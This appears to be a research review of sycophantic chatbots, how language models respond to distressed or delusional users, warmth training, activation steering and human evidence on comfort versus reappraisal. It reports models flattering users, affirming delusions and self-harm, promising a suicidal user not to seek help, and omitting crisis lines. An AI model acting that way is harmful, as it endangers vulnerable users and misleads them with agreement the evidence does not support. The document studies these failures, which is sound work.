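Only one of the study's four main outcomes differed significantly between users of the agreeable and neutral chatbots. People usually prefer to ask friends and family for personal advice, and this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among users of the agreeable chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, how open they were to being wrong, or how favorably they rated themselves against others.

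They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (d = 0.20). The researchers had preregistered this measure, but only as exploratory. Participants spent as much time with other people as before, so any change was in how they felt about that time.

One explanation is that friends seem less understanding by comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the agreeable chatbot, the difference was 0.13 points. In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the agreeable chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough. A person who feels that way about the situation with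 Dana may never describe it to a friend who knows the office and could say the accusation sounds unlikely.

These effects are small, and nobody knows whether they last or grow. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations might have stronger effects. But many everyday conversations carry less risk of bad advice than the ones in this study, and newer models may agree less readily than GPT-4o did when given these instructions.

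In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Still, nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two styles.

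### When the user is right

Some users have been wronged. If somebody writes that their partner hit them, a reply that considers both perspectives could add to the harm. Some participants in the live-chat experiment may also have been right about their conflict, and being less willing to apologize could be a good result for them. Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can support someone who was treated unfairly, and that tentative agreement can build trust while leaving room for other explanations.

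The appropriate amount of agreement also depends on what the user wants from the conversation. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng, raised questions about how to interpret the experiments. In their response, Cheng and colleagues write that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play, such as adviser or source of a neutral outside opinion. A chatbot often has several of these roles at once, so no one group of humans is a perfect standard.

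The measures even differ on what counts as a fault. Suppose a user blames themselves and the model answers that they did nothing wrong. Chi and colleagues' rubric classifies this as reframing because it contradicts the user's judgment. Cheng and colleagues give a very similar reply as an example of sycophancy because it tells the user what they may have hoped to hear. Either description can be correct, depending on what the user did.

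Calibrated endorsement would mean agreeing only as strongly as the evidence allows. Let p be the probability that the user's account is correct, B the benefit of backing a person who was wronged, and C the harm of backing a false account. If withholding judgment counts as zero, endorsement is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a false endorsement does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should be more than 75% sure before it agrees. Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but the formula shows why the two cases differ. A person whose partner hit them has direct knowledge of it, and hearing plainly that it was wrong may help them seek safety. The user who lost the promotion offers no evidence about Dana beyond "I know", and the first of the two replies already comforts them without accusing her. Endorsing the claim would add little and could damage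 an innocent colleague's reputation.

The model also has to judge each part of an account separately. It can accept that Dana got the job, treat her visit to the manager as something the user believes, and leave her motive open. Often the best way to raise or lower p is to ask a question such as "How did you find out that she'd spoken to your manager?" *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al.) recommends such follow-up questions but warns that asking for evidence every time would make conversations worse. The model should not, for example, ask someone who has just described an assault to prove it.

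Current tests don't show whether a model is calibrated in this way. A model that blamed every user, including those who had been wronged, would get a perfect zero on ELEPHANT's moral score. Chi and colleagues told their judges to record what a reply does and ignore whether it was the right thing to say, so the lower scores for the therapist role don't show that agreement was withheld in the right cases. A more suitable test would vary the evidence and keep the distress the same. In one version of the message, the user could quote an email in which Dana blames them for her own mistake, and in another they could only suspect that she did. A calibrated model would be equally kind in both but take the user's side much more firmly in the first.

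## Why a model that notices distress may still answer badly

Researchers have tested at least three explanations for why a model may recognize distress and still answer badly. The distress may not trigger a response the model is capable of giving. The model may favor its own incomplete reply over a more complete one. Its developer may have made it too agreeable by training it to be warm. All three can be true of the same reply. Only some of the studies changed something about the model or the conversation and then compared the replies, so only those can show causes.

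### The same distress with and without a delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations to find out whether models treat distress differently when the user also has a delusion, a firmly held belief that is out of touch with reality. They collected 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusion, then used Claude Opus 4.6 to recombine features of these cases into 30 fictional people. Some believe they are in a relationship with the chatbot, some that it is conscious or godlike, and some that they have a divine mission.

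Another language model plays the user for 16 messages. The user begins with small talk, becomes mildly distressed, later loses sleep or struggles at work, and in the last four messages mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt somebody. Each fictional person has two versions with the same opening and instructions for showing distress, but only one has the delusion. A consistent difference between the replies to the two versions must therefore come from the delusion or from how it changes the user's messages.

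An LLM judge recorded whether each reply contained a safety intervention, which meant advising the user to seek professional, medical, psychological or social support. The judge agreed closely with human annotators on this. The table shows how often the models intervened during the last four messages:

| Model | Without delusion | With delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
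| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% |

These figures combine three schedules for how the distress built up. On the schedule that gave each phase four messages, OLMo-3-7B's rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened almost every time, so not all language models have this problem. The models that did worst are small, and the researchers ran all six models with reasoning switched off.

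An intervention doesn't make the whole reply safe. Llama 3.3 70B intervened more often when the user had a delusion, but it also confirmed the delusion or let it pass in 41% of its replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5% of theirs.

In one pair of conversations, a 26-year-old man tells OLMo-3-7B that he has been hitting his head. In the version without a delusion, the model calls this serious and urges him to phone someone. In the other, he describes the pain as a spiritual discipline, and the model calls this "a beautiful and profound way to look at it".

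### Whether the models had noticed

Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the four weaker models recognize distress equally well whether or not the user has a delusion, but fail to act on it when there is one. To test whether the delusion kept the models from recognizing distress, the researchers had them rate it as none, mild or moderate before replying. During the last four messages, the models chose "moderate", the highest level, for 93.6% to 100% of messages without a delusion and 88.1% to 99.4% of messages with one.

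This is good evidence that the models noticed serious distress, but not that they understood the danger. "Moderate" covers everything from hopelessness or low mood with poor sleep to a suicide plan. A model could give the right rating because the user sounds desperate, and still treat the planned act as a religious choice rather than a threat to the user's life. The models also gave these ratings only when asked, so in an ordinary chat they may not have assessed the distress at all.

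The wording of the messages doesn't explain the difference either. Users with a delusion wrote longer messages, expressed more certainty and addressed the chatbot as "you" far more often, but they used words related to suicide about as often as other users, or more often. When the researchers adjusted for these and many other differences in vocabulary, the delusion still reduced interventions in the dangerous phase.

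### Eight ways to prepare a reply

If the models can give a safe reply but don't recognize when they need to, a reminder should help. Aquilina and colleagues therefore tested the four weaker models in eight conditions. In six of them, the model first completed a separate task, and the result went into its instructions for the reply. The last column shows how strongly the replies confirmed the delusion, on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

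| Condition | Before the reply | Interventions, no delusion | Interventions, delusion | Confirms delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing beyond a short instruction to be concise and natural | 47% | 36% | 0.88 |
| Distress | The model rates the user's distress | 58% | 38% | 0.83 |
| Delusion | The model decides whether the user has a delusion, and which | 47% | 39% | 0.66 |
| Guidance | The model recommends how to reply | 46% | 34% | 0.88 |
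| Distress and guidance | The model rates distress, then recommends | 58% | 43% | 0.75 |
| Delusion and guidance | The model checks for a delusion, then recommends | 58% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Summary | The model summarizes the conversation | 41% | 28% | 0.94 |
| Safety instruction | Nothing, but a fixed instruction calls for care and boundaries | 53% | 40% | 0.75 |

Assessing distress raised the intervention rate by 11 points when the user had no delusion but by only 2 points when the user had one. The judge's ratings of how far each reply enabled harm followed the same pattern. In the researchers' statistical model, assessing distress multiplied the odds of a worse rating by 0.36 when the user had no delusion. When the user had one, that multiplier rose by a factor of 2.69 to 0.97, which left almost no benefit.

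A model can rate a user's distress correctly and still answer badly because the rating leaves out the belief that makes a harmful act seem reasonable. In one conversation, a student who believed that the chatbot was conscious hadn't eaten for three days. Llama 3.1 8B rated his distress correctly and recommended listening, validating his emotions and encouraging him to seek help "if necessary", which is reasonable advice for many upset people. But its reply then told him that their connection was all that mattered and that he shouldn't worry about physical hunger. When models wrote guidance after rating distress in delusional conversations, only 3.7% of their recommendations contained any term related to delusions.

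A model can assess a user accurately and still answer badly, even when no delusion is involved. A widowed teacher says that she has stopped taking her blood pressure medication and asks the chatbot not to call anyone. Before replying, Qwen3-30B noted in writing that she intended to die. It then promised not to call anyone and praised her courage in letting go. The instructions for that reply included the assessment, so the model had the right information but didn't use it.

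Checking for a delusion before writing guidance was the only condition that reliably reduced the confirmation of delusions; guidance alone did not. Once the model has identified the belief as a delusion, it can write guidance to respond to the distress without accepting the belief. In one example, a woman is convinced that a care facility is poisoning her mother and that God wants her to take her mother out. With no preparation, Qwen3-30B encouraged the plan. After identifying the delusion, it acknowledged how strongly she felt and asked her to speak to a mental health professional before doing anything irreversible.

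Despite the improvement, models still intervened less often than in conversations without a delusion (45% compared with 58%). They also became more dismissive of the user's emotions, though the human annotators agreed poorly on that measure. GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 and less dismissive, so a reply can be safe without dismissing the user's emotions.

The method also depends on the model recognizing delusions, which some of the models did badly. OLMo-3-7B, whose interventions fell most, was also the worst at recognizing them and missed 80% of the delusional messages. Llama 3.1 8B made the opposite error and found a delusion in 62% of the messages without one. When a worried daughter wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her sick mother, it diagnosed a spiritual delusion and questioned her belief that the doctors had given up. The models' instructions listed the three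 kinds of delusion in the study, so the models might do worse with kinds that were not listed, such as a belief that colleagues are plotting against the user.

The simulated user reacts to each reply, so a better early reply can make the rest of the conversation easier. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the differences between conditions therefore combine the effect of the preparation with the effect of the different conversation that follows.

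### Accepting the premise again and again

Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the failure builds up over the conversation. Each time the model goes along with a delusional premise, it adds to what the researchers call "narrative debt", until it no longer intervenes when the user is in danger. Something similar could happen in the invented conversation about the promotion, where a model that has agreed five times that Dana is a saboteur would have to contradict itself to question the claim.

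The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is correlational. GPT-5.4 labeled 1,200 replies using the categories of the ELEPHANT benchmark, which include accepting the user's framing and validating emotions. For each reply in the dangerous phase, the researchers counted how many replies in a row had accepted the user's framing. Longer runs of acceptance went with fewer interventions when the user had a delusion (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more when the user did not (0.26). After at least four accepting replies in a row, models intervened 24% of the time if the user had a delusion and 60% of the time otherwise.

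The opposite signs make sense because accepting the user's account in ordinary distress usually means accepting that the user is in trouble, which is a reason to suggest help. Accepting that self-harm is sacred removes that reason. Runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer interventions in both kinds of conversation (about −0.33), so validation can't explain why the models did worse with delusions in particular.

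But these correlations could appear even if nothing accumulates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely accept delusions and almost always intervene, while OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B often accept them and rarely intervene. Pooling all six models would therefore correlate acceptance with missing interventions, even if the length of the run had no effect on any single model. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B also hardly intervened at any point in the delusional conversations, so they showed no gradual decline.

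How quickly distress increased did not affect the average results. This isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis, because every schedule had 12 messages before the dangerous phase, so acceptance had about the same time to build up in each. A better test would use two fixed sets of earlier replies, one accepting the delusion and one challenging it, follow each with the same crisis message, and compare what the model writes next.

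### When the model prefers its own reply

A model may also leave out a step because it doesn't favor replies that include that step. Rein and colleagues tested this with replies that had failed a criterion in DistressBench, such as giving the number of a crisis line. They showed the model its own reply next to a clinician-written one that met the criterion and asked which was the better message to send. They randomized the order and didn't tell the model who had written each reply or what the criterion was. In a separate question, they showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it.

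The test used 120 conversations and 22 of the 25 models. The researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick from the main result because it often failed to tell deliberately weak replies from the clinicians' replies. For the other 21, they divided up the rubric weight that the models had lost on the tested criteria:

| Result of the comparison | Share of lost weight |
|---|---|
| The model could tell which reply met the criterion but didn't prefer it | 85.0% |
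| The model preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own lacked | 7.1% |
| The model preferred the clinician's reply without naming what its own lacked | 3.9% |
| The model couldn't tell which reply met the criterion | 4.1% |

Inability to understand the criteria therefore explains very little of the loss. The 85.0% is harder to interpret because the model chose between whole replies, which differed in much more than the missing step. A model might judge that the crisis line belongs in the reply and still choose its own version for its tone or structure. In most cases, the models chose their own reply without arguing in their written reasons that the omission was right. They explicitly defended it in 39.4% of cases for crisis services and other human help, 33.6% for de-escalation and only 5.3% for compassion.

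Length had some influence. Models chose the clinician's reply in 5.3% of cases when it was shortest relative to their own and in 15.8% when it was longest. Even when the two replies were within 20% of each other in length, the models chose their own 92.8% of the time.

The author of the alternative reply mattered more. When Rein and colleagues replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same criterion, the share of cases in which models chose the alternative rose from 10.4% to 34.0%. Part of the preference was therefore due to how the clinicians write rather than the missing behavior. The models chose replies from their own developer's other models slightly less often than those from competitors. For these reasons, the researchers treat 85.0% as an upper limit.

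Some models also consistently favor one option when comparing replies. In pairs where neither reply met the criterion, three models never chose the alternative and one always did. These four models' choices are weak evidence of their standards for crisis support.

A model can prefer a better reply without being able to write one. In 300 conversations, the model had preferred the clinician's reply to its own and correctly named what its reply lacked. When the researchers gave it that explanation and asked it to try again, the new reply met the failed criterion only 53.2% of the time.

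### When the model may be right

The rubrics are not always a better guide to a good reply than the model's preference. About a third of the tested criteria dealt with disclaimers, which the clinicians had given little weight, so a model may well be right to prefer a reply without a disclaimer.

The clinicians in the study hardly agreed on which replies they would send, so their judgment can't settle every case either. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the rubrics are clinically correct. The case for the models is much weaker when a user is in immediate danger and the reply contains no crisis line.

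### Training a model to be warm

Training might also make models too agreeable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

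The original and warm versions answered the same questions, each with a known correct answer. The original versions got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the model and topic. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points in a statistical model that accounts for differences between models and topics. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes harder conditions, such as questions that include a false belief.

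The researchers also added a personal sentence to each question. Warmth training did the most damage when that sentence expressed sadness, which is when someone might most want a warm reply. In those cases, the difference between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, and anger and happiness had no reliable effect.

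Warm models also agreed more often with users who were wrong. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

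Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so general damage to the models or their safeguards doesn't explain the errors.

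The most useful control was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so additional training alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth, but the contrast makes warmth the most likely cause. Instructing models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

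This study is about factual answers, not emotional support. The researchers chose questions with known answers so that they could count errors, which isn't possible with a message about Dana's motives. They also report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. The result makes it plausible that a warm model would agree with a sad user's unfounded accusation, but it doesn't explain why a model would omit a crisis line.

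Developers also use more elaborate training than this, and the five models are now old. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons warmth might reduce accuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from human writing to do the same. The people who rate replies during training may also reward warmth over correctness, which fits the finding that lay readers often overlook endorsement. The experiment tested neither reason, because it used rewritten examples instead of human ratings.

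Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation between comfort and endorsement, but this need not contradict these results. They compared replies from one model at a time, while Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models themselves. Training can make all of a model's replies warmer and more agreeable without making its warmest replies the most agreeable ones.

### Changing a model's internal activity

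Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it writes. If a model represents empathy internally, strengthening that representation might improve its replies. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tried this with three small models. Jisun first found patterns of activity in the models that separated counselors' high-empathy replies from their low-empathy ones. One set concerned understanding the person's experience, and the other concerned responding with feeling.

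Adding the pattern for feeling raised an automated empathy score by 0.29 on a two-point scale in Qwen2.5-7B. This was about 26% of the difference in score between the model's normal replies to emotional messages and its replies to neutral ones. The corresponding figures were 8% in Llama 3.1 8B and 4% in Gemma 2 9B. Human ratings didn't establish that the replies had become more empathic. Adding the pattern for understanding had no measurable effect, but the scoring method was too crude to detect a small one.

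These patterns concern empathy in a reply rather than danger in a user's message, so the experiment doesn't test the recognition-action gap directly. It does show that researchers can find a relevant pattern inside a model without being able to use it to control what the model writes.

### Which explanations have causal support

Warmth training is the explanation with the strongest causal evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues compared each model with a version of itself that differed only in the added training, so their experiment supports the claim that warmth training makes models more likely to agree with false beliefs. It doesn't show how much of the sycophancy in today's chatbots comes from such training.

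Aquilina and colleagues provide good causal evidence that a delusion makes some small models less likely to suggest help, at least to simulated users. Their evidence that these models lack a trigger is weaker. Assessing distress did increase interventions in ordinary conversations, as this explanation predicts. But the models still didn't intervene in 42% of the replies they wrote right after the assessment, so a missing trigger can't be the whole explanation. The evidence for narrative debt is only correlational.

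Rein and colleagues' comparison shows what models prefer when given both replies, but not that this preference caused the original omission. It is still the only one of these studies that addresses the strongest models' main weakness, which is leaving out the particular service or safety step a situation requires. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never failed in the simulations with delusions, where any suggestion to seek support counted as an intervention. DistressBench requires the specific step, and even the best model tested sometimes left one out. To test whether preferences cause such omissions, researchers could train a model to prefer the more complete replies and then check whether it includes the missing steps when it writes its own.

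## Which replies help a distressed person

Teaching a model to write more complete replies is worthwhile only if the added parts help people. Research on support between people suggests that comforting a distressed person makes them feel closer to the listener, while helping them see the event differently does more to reduce its emotional effect. The evidence on crises is mostly correlational, and experiments with model-written replies have mainly measured what recipients thought of the replies.

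### Feeling better and recovering

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, distinguish relief, which is feeling better after a conversation, from recovery, which means that the event upsets the person less when they think of it or encounter it again. They argue that many people confuse the two when they believe that talking about a painful experience gets it out of their system. On their account, someone who simply retells an event judges it just as they did the first time, so the same emotion comes back.

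In one experiment, 89 psychology students each brought a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. The guest watched a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the students to show empathy or stay emotionally neutral. About half of each group also had to offer a more positive view, for example that the footage had helped to close the cattle markets it showed. Two days later, 81 guests came back and watched the film again.

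| Listener | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Loneliness after talking (20–100) | Benefit of the talk (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 29.78 | 4.62 |
| Empathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 31.45 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 35.05 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 35.13 | 3.70 |

Reframing lowered distress both times. After the second viewing, people whose listener had reframed the film had an average distress score of 5.70, compared with 7.08 for the others (a d of about 0.6). Empathy at first left people slightly more upset than a neutral listener did, but this difference disappeared within two days. It also made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but only on the day of the conversation. They tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial too, although that difference could be due to chance.

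The instructions told the empathy-only listeners never to give an opinion about the film, so they validated feelings without endorsing anything. The experiment therefore shows the limits of validation itself, not of over-validation. It doesn't show that validation is useless, because the reframing listeners were also told to insist that the guest's emotions were normal and legitimate. Reframing also included good news about what had happened since the events in the film, and a chatbot has no such facts to offer the person who lost the promotion to Dana.

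Nils and Rimé cite a similar result from a 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues, in which people also talked after an upsetting film. Only those whose listener challenged their view, not those whose listener was supportive, recovered better than people who hadn't talked.

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) used a written exchange, which is closer to a chatbot conversation. The 115 participants, mostly students, spent 15 minutes writing about a stressful event in their lives. Half explored their deepest emotions, and half looked for positive consequences and other ways of seeing the event. Each then received a comforting reply, a reappraising reply or no reply. The replies were fixed texts, but participants believed that another participant had written them.

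Among people who had written about their emotions, negative feelings averaged 1.64 out of 5 after the reappraising reply, 2.35 after the comforting one and 2.19 after no reply, so the comforting reply did no better than no reply. Yet participants rated the reappraising and comforting replies as almost equally appropriate, pleasant and supportive, and these ratings were nearly unrelated to how they felt (a correlation of 0.09). For people who had already reappraised the event in their writing, the type of reply made no difference.

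The researchers used only one text of each kind, so the result may depend on the wording. The comforting reply told every writer that the sender had been through something similar, which may have sounded hollow. The reappraising reply praised how the writer had dealt with the situation, which may explain part of its advantage. The researchers also measured feelings only once, right after the reply.

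### Comforting messages and unnoticed help

Communication researchers grade comforting messages by how "person-centered" they are, meaning how fully they acknowledge, explore and validate the other person's feelings and perspective. In reply to the message about Dana, "It's only a job" would score low and "Sorry, that's bad luck" would score somewhere in the middle. A high-scoring reply would be "Six years is a long time to put in. What has been the worst part of today?"

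People generally rate messages as more helpful when they are highly person-centered, but much of this evidence comes from participants who read imagined conversations. Batenburg and Das note that a person's opinion of a message may not match its effect on their distress. Burleson and Goldsmith proposed in 1998 that comforting works when the conversation leads people to reappraise the event themselves. If so, comfort and reappraisal are compatible, and a good question about someone's feelings can start both. Batenburg and Das's experiment can't test this idea because the writers had no chance to answer the reply.

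Support can also help more when the recipient doesn't notice it. A 2000 diary study by Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler followed couples in which one partner was preparing for the New York bar exam. Support that only the giver reported was associated with better mood in the examinee, while support that the examinee noticed tended to be associated with worse mood. This is a correlation, and partners may have helped more openly on bad days. But Bolger and Amarel later found a similar pattern in experiments with women who expected to give a speech. The women were calmed more by indirect advice than by open advice from a supposed fellow participant who was working with the researchers.

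One explanation is that obvious help implies that the person can't cope. The finding doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because someone who writes to one about their feelings will notice the reply. It may still be a reason to prefer a question that lets the user work out the next step over a list of instructions.

### Going over the problem again and again

Support that brings two people closer can also keep them focused on the problem. *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (Rose, 2002) introduced the term co-rumination for discussing and revisiting problems at length, speculating about them and dwelling on negative feelings. Among 608 pupils in the third to ninth grades, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more signs of depression and anxiety. Girls reported more co-rumination than boys, which partly accounted for their closer friendships and greater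 distress.

Co-rumination is linked to depression, but only weakly. Dong, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms*, pooled 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults and found a correlation of 0.128, which means co-rumination accounts for less than 2% of the differences in symptoms. Part of this link may come from the person's own habit of brooding. Another meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.15 with mental health problems, which fell to 0.08 after adjusting for rumination. The correlation with relationship quality was much larger, at 0.42.

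These studies can't show that co-rumination causes depression, since depressed people have more to talk about. The evidence is also not all negative. *More benefits than costs* examines changes within the same person instead of differences between people, and its title suggests a more favorable balance.

In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, adolescents who felt supported by their best friend had fewer symptoms of anxiety, depression and stress, while those who co-ruminated more had more symptoms of all three. Both associations held after adjusting for earlier distress. The difference may depend on whether the friends get past discussing the problem. According to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*, co-rumination worsens mood particularly when neither friend tries to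 move on to a distraction or a solution.

A chatbot can answer a twentieth message about Dana as readily as the first, while a friend eventually has to sleep. None of these studies involved chatbots, so they don't show whether a long conversation with one would have the same effect.

### Helpline calls and therapy

The closest evidence on helping someone in a crisis, such as a person who may be about to attempt suicide, comes from studies in which researchers listened to helpline calls and recorded what the helper did and how the caller changed. In the largest study, they monitored 2,611 calls to 14 helplines and analyzed 1,431 crisis calls in detail. Calls went better when helpers showed empathy and respect, built good contact and worked on the problem together with the caller. Active listening, in which the helper mainly reflects back what the caller has said, was not related to better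 outcomes.

An older study by Mishara and Daigle, *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, points in a somewhat different direction. It analyzed 617 calls from suicidal people to two centers. Callers' depressed mood eased in 14% of calls, and the urgency of their suicidal state fell in 27%. In 68%, helper and caller reached an agreement, or "contract", and follow-up data showed that callers kept more than half of these. Depression fell more when helpers used a larger share of nondirective replies, in the tradition of psychologist Carl Rogers. But the calls were fairly directive overall, so the result supports adding some nondirective listening to practical guidance rather than replacing it.

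All these links between helper behavior and outcome are correlations. A caller who is calm enough to make a plan gives the helper more opportunity to solve problems, and may have been about to feel better anyway. An angry or very drunk caller can make the same helper sound less warm.

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) reports that 1,617 callers in crisis who weren't suicidal became less hopeless during calls to eight US centers, and *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) found that suicidality fell among 1,085 suicidal callers to the same centers. Neither study compared callers with people who hadn't called. People tend to phone at their worst moment, so some would have improved without help. Only about half of the first group and 35% of the second took part in the follow-up within three weeks.

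The strongest evidence comes from a 2013 trial by Gould and colleagues. Crisis centers in the US national lifeline network trained their counselors in suicide intervention, in a random order. The researchers monitored calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centers. Callers who spoke to trained counselors were more likely to sound less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end. The training changed few of the counselors' recorded behaviors, so it isn't clear what made the difference. Calls with better outcomes tended to include talk about the caller's reasons for living and about friends or family who could help, but this finding is again correlational.

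A 2018 meta-analysis by Elliott, Bohart, Watson and Murphy found a moderate correlation (0.28) between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes across 82 samples with 6,138 clients. That corresponds to about 8% of the variance in outcomes. Some of the correlation may arise because clients who are getting better come to see their therapist as more empathic. Therapy also usually lasts many sessions, so the correlation can't be used to predict the effect of one empathic paragraph from a chatbot.

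### Replies written by models

Models can make people feel heard. In a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people described a difficult situation and received a reply written by either Microsoft's Bing chatbot or another person. The chatbot identified their emotions more accurately, and its replies made them feel more heard. But recipients felt less heard when a reply was labeled as coming from an AI. Outside raters found that the chatbot offered more emotional support and held back on practical suggestions, unlike the models in many other studies, which give advice too early.

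People who open ChatGPT know they are writing to an AI, so a blind comparison probably overstates how heard they will feel. But labeling a reply as AI may affect people's opinion of it more than its influence on them. In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted replies labeled as AI less but were swayed by them just as much.

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked 431 people to imagine that a stranger had written them an abusive message on social media, such as "You are a loser" or "You deserve to die." Each person then read three replies offering support, one from GPT-4o, one from a layperson and one from a mental health professional. The replies appeared in random order, and participants were not told who had written which.

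| Rating | GPT-4o | Layperson | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard (1–7) | 5.43 | 4.39 | 4.15 |
| Ability to cope (1–7) | 5.45 | 3.96 | 3.83 |
| Well-being (1–7) | 5.43 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.03 | 2.64 |

When participants saw the three replies side by side, 68% preferred GPT-4o's, rising to 81% for the severe messages. GPT-4o's replies were longer, but this did not explain the differences. Results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

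The "psychological outcomes" that Bergner and colleagues report (feeling heard, coping and well-being) are closer to ratings of the reply. One coping question was whether the response helped the person make a plan of action, and one well-being question was whether it made them more relaxed. Participants had only imagined the harassment, and they answered straight after reading the reply. The researchers took no baseline measurement and didn't check whether anyone later coped better. The study is good evidence of how people judge GPT-4o's replies, but it doesn't show whether the replies reduce distress.

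The comparison with professionals is also partly unfair because it judges only single replies. A therapist would normally ask what had happened before giving advice, and one of the professionals' replies suggested talking through how the comment had made the person feel. Models also gave more advice, averaging 5.6 coping strategies per reply compared with 1.3 from people. About two thirds of the models' strategies dealt with the problem directly, such as by reporting or confronting the harasser, while laypeople mostly suggested ignoring or blocking, but nobody tested which advice works better against a stranger who sends death wishes.

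People who give advice for a living also preferred model-written replies in *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Teachers, coaches, counselors and others compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without being told who had written each one. They ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments, and by a wider margin when judging long-term benefit. Those long-term judgments are predictions, because nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice. GPT-4o also ranked above the newer GPT-5 on every measure except avoiding sycophancy.

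### Reappraisal guided by a chatbot

Reappraisal helped recovery most in the experiments between people, so a chatbot that guides users through it is an obvious thing to try. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, built one with GPT-4o and tested it on 100 employees of a large US technology company. The chatbot asked 11 questions about a stressful situation at work. The first seven covered what had happened and how the person thought, felt and behaved. It asked only afterwards whether the event justified such strong feelings, and whether the person could see it as a challenge instead of a threat. It offered no interpretations, so any new view had to come from the user.

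Participants' average stress about their situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale during a chatbot session of about 23 minutes. They also came to see stress as somewhat less harmful, but their sense of how demanding the situation was and how well they could cope didn't change reliably. These are outcomes measured in users, though very short-term ones. The study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused the changes. Several participants said that writing the problem down had helped, as a journal might have. The study also has no data on people who gave up partway through.

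Participants disagreed about validation. One appreciated confirmation that they had missed nothing, even though it didn't change their view. Another found "lots of validation" and thought it might have been better if the chatbot had challenged them.

### Timing, severity and what the person asked for

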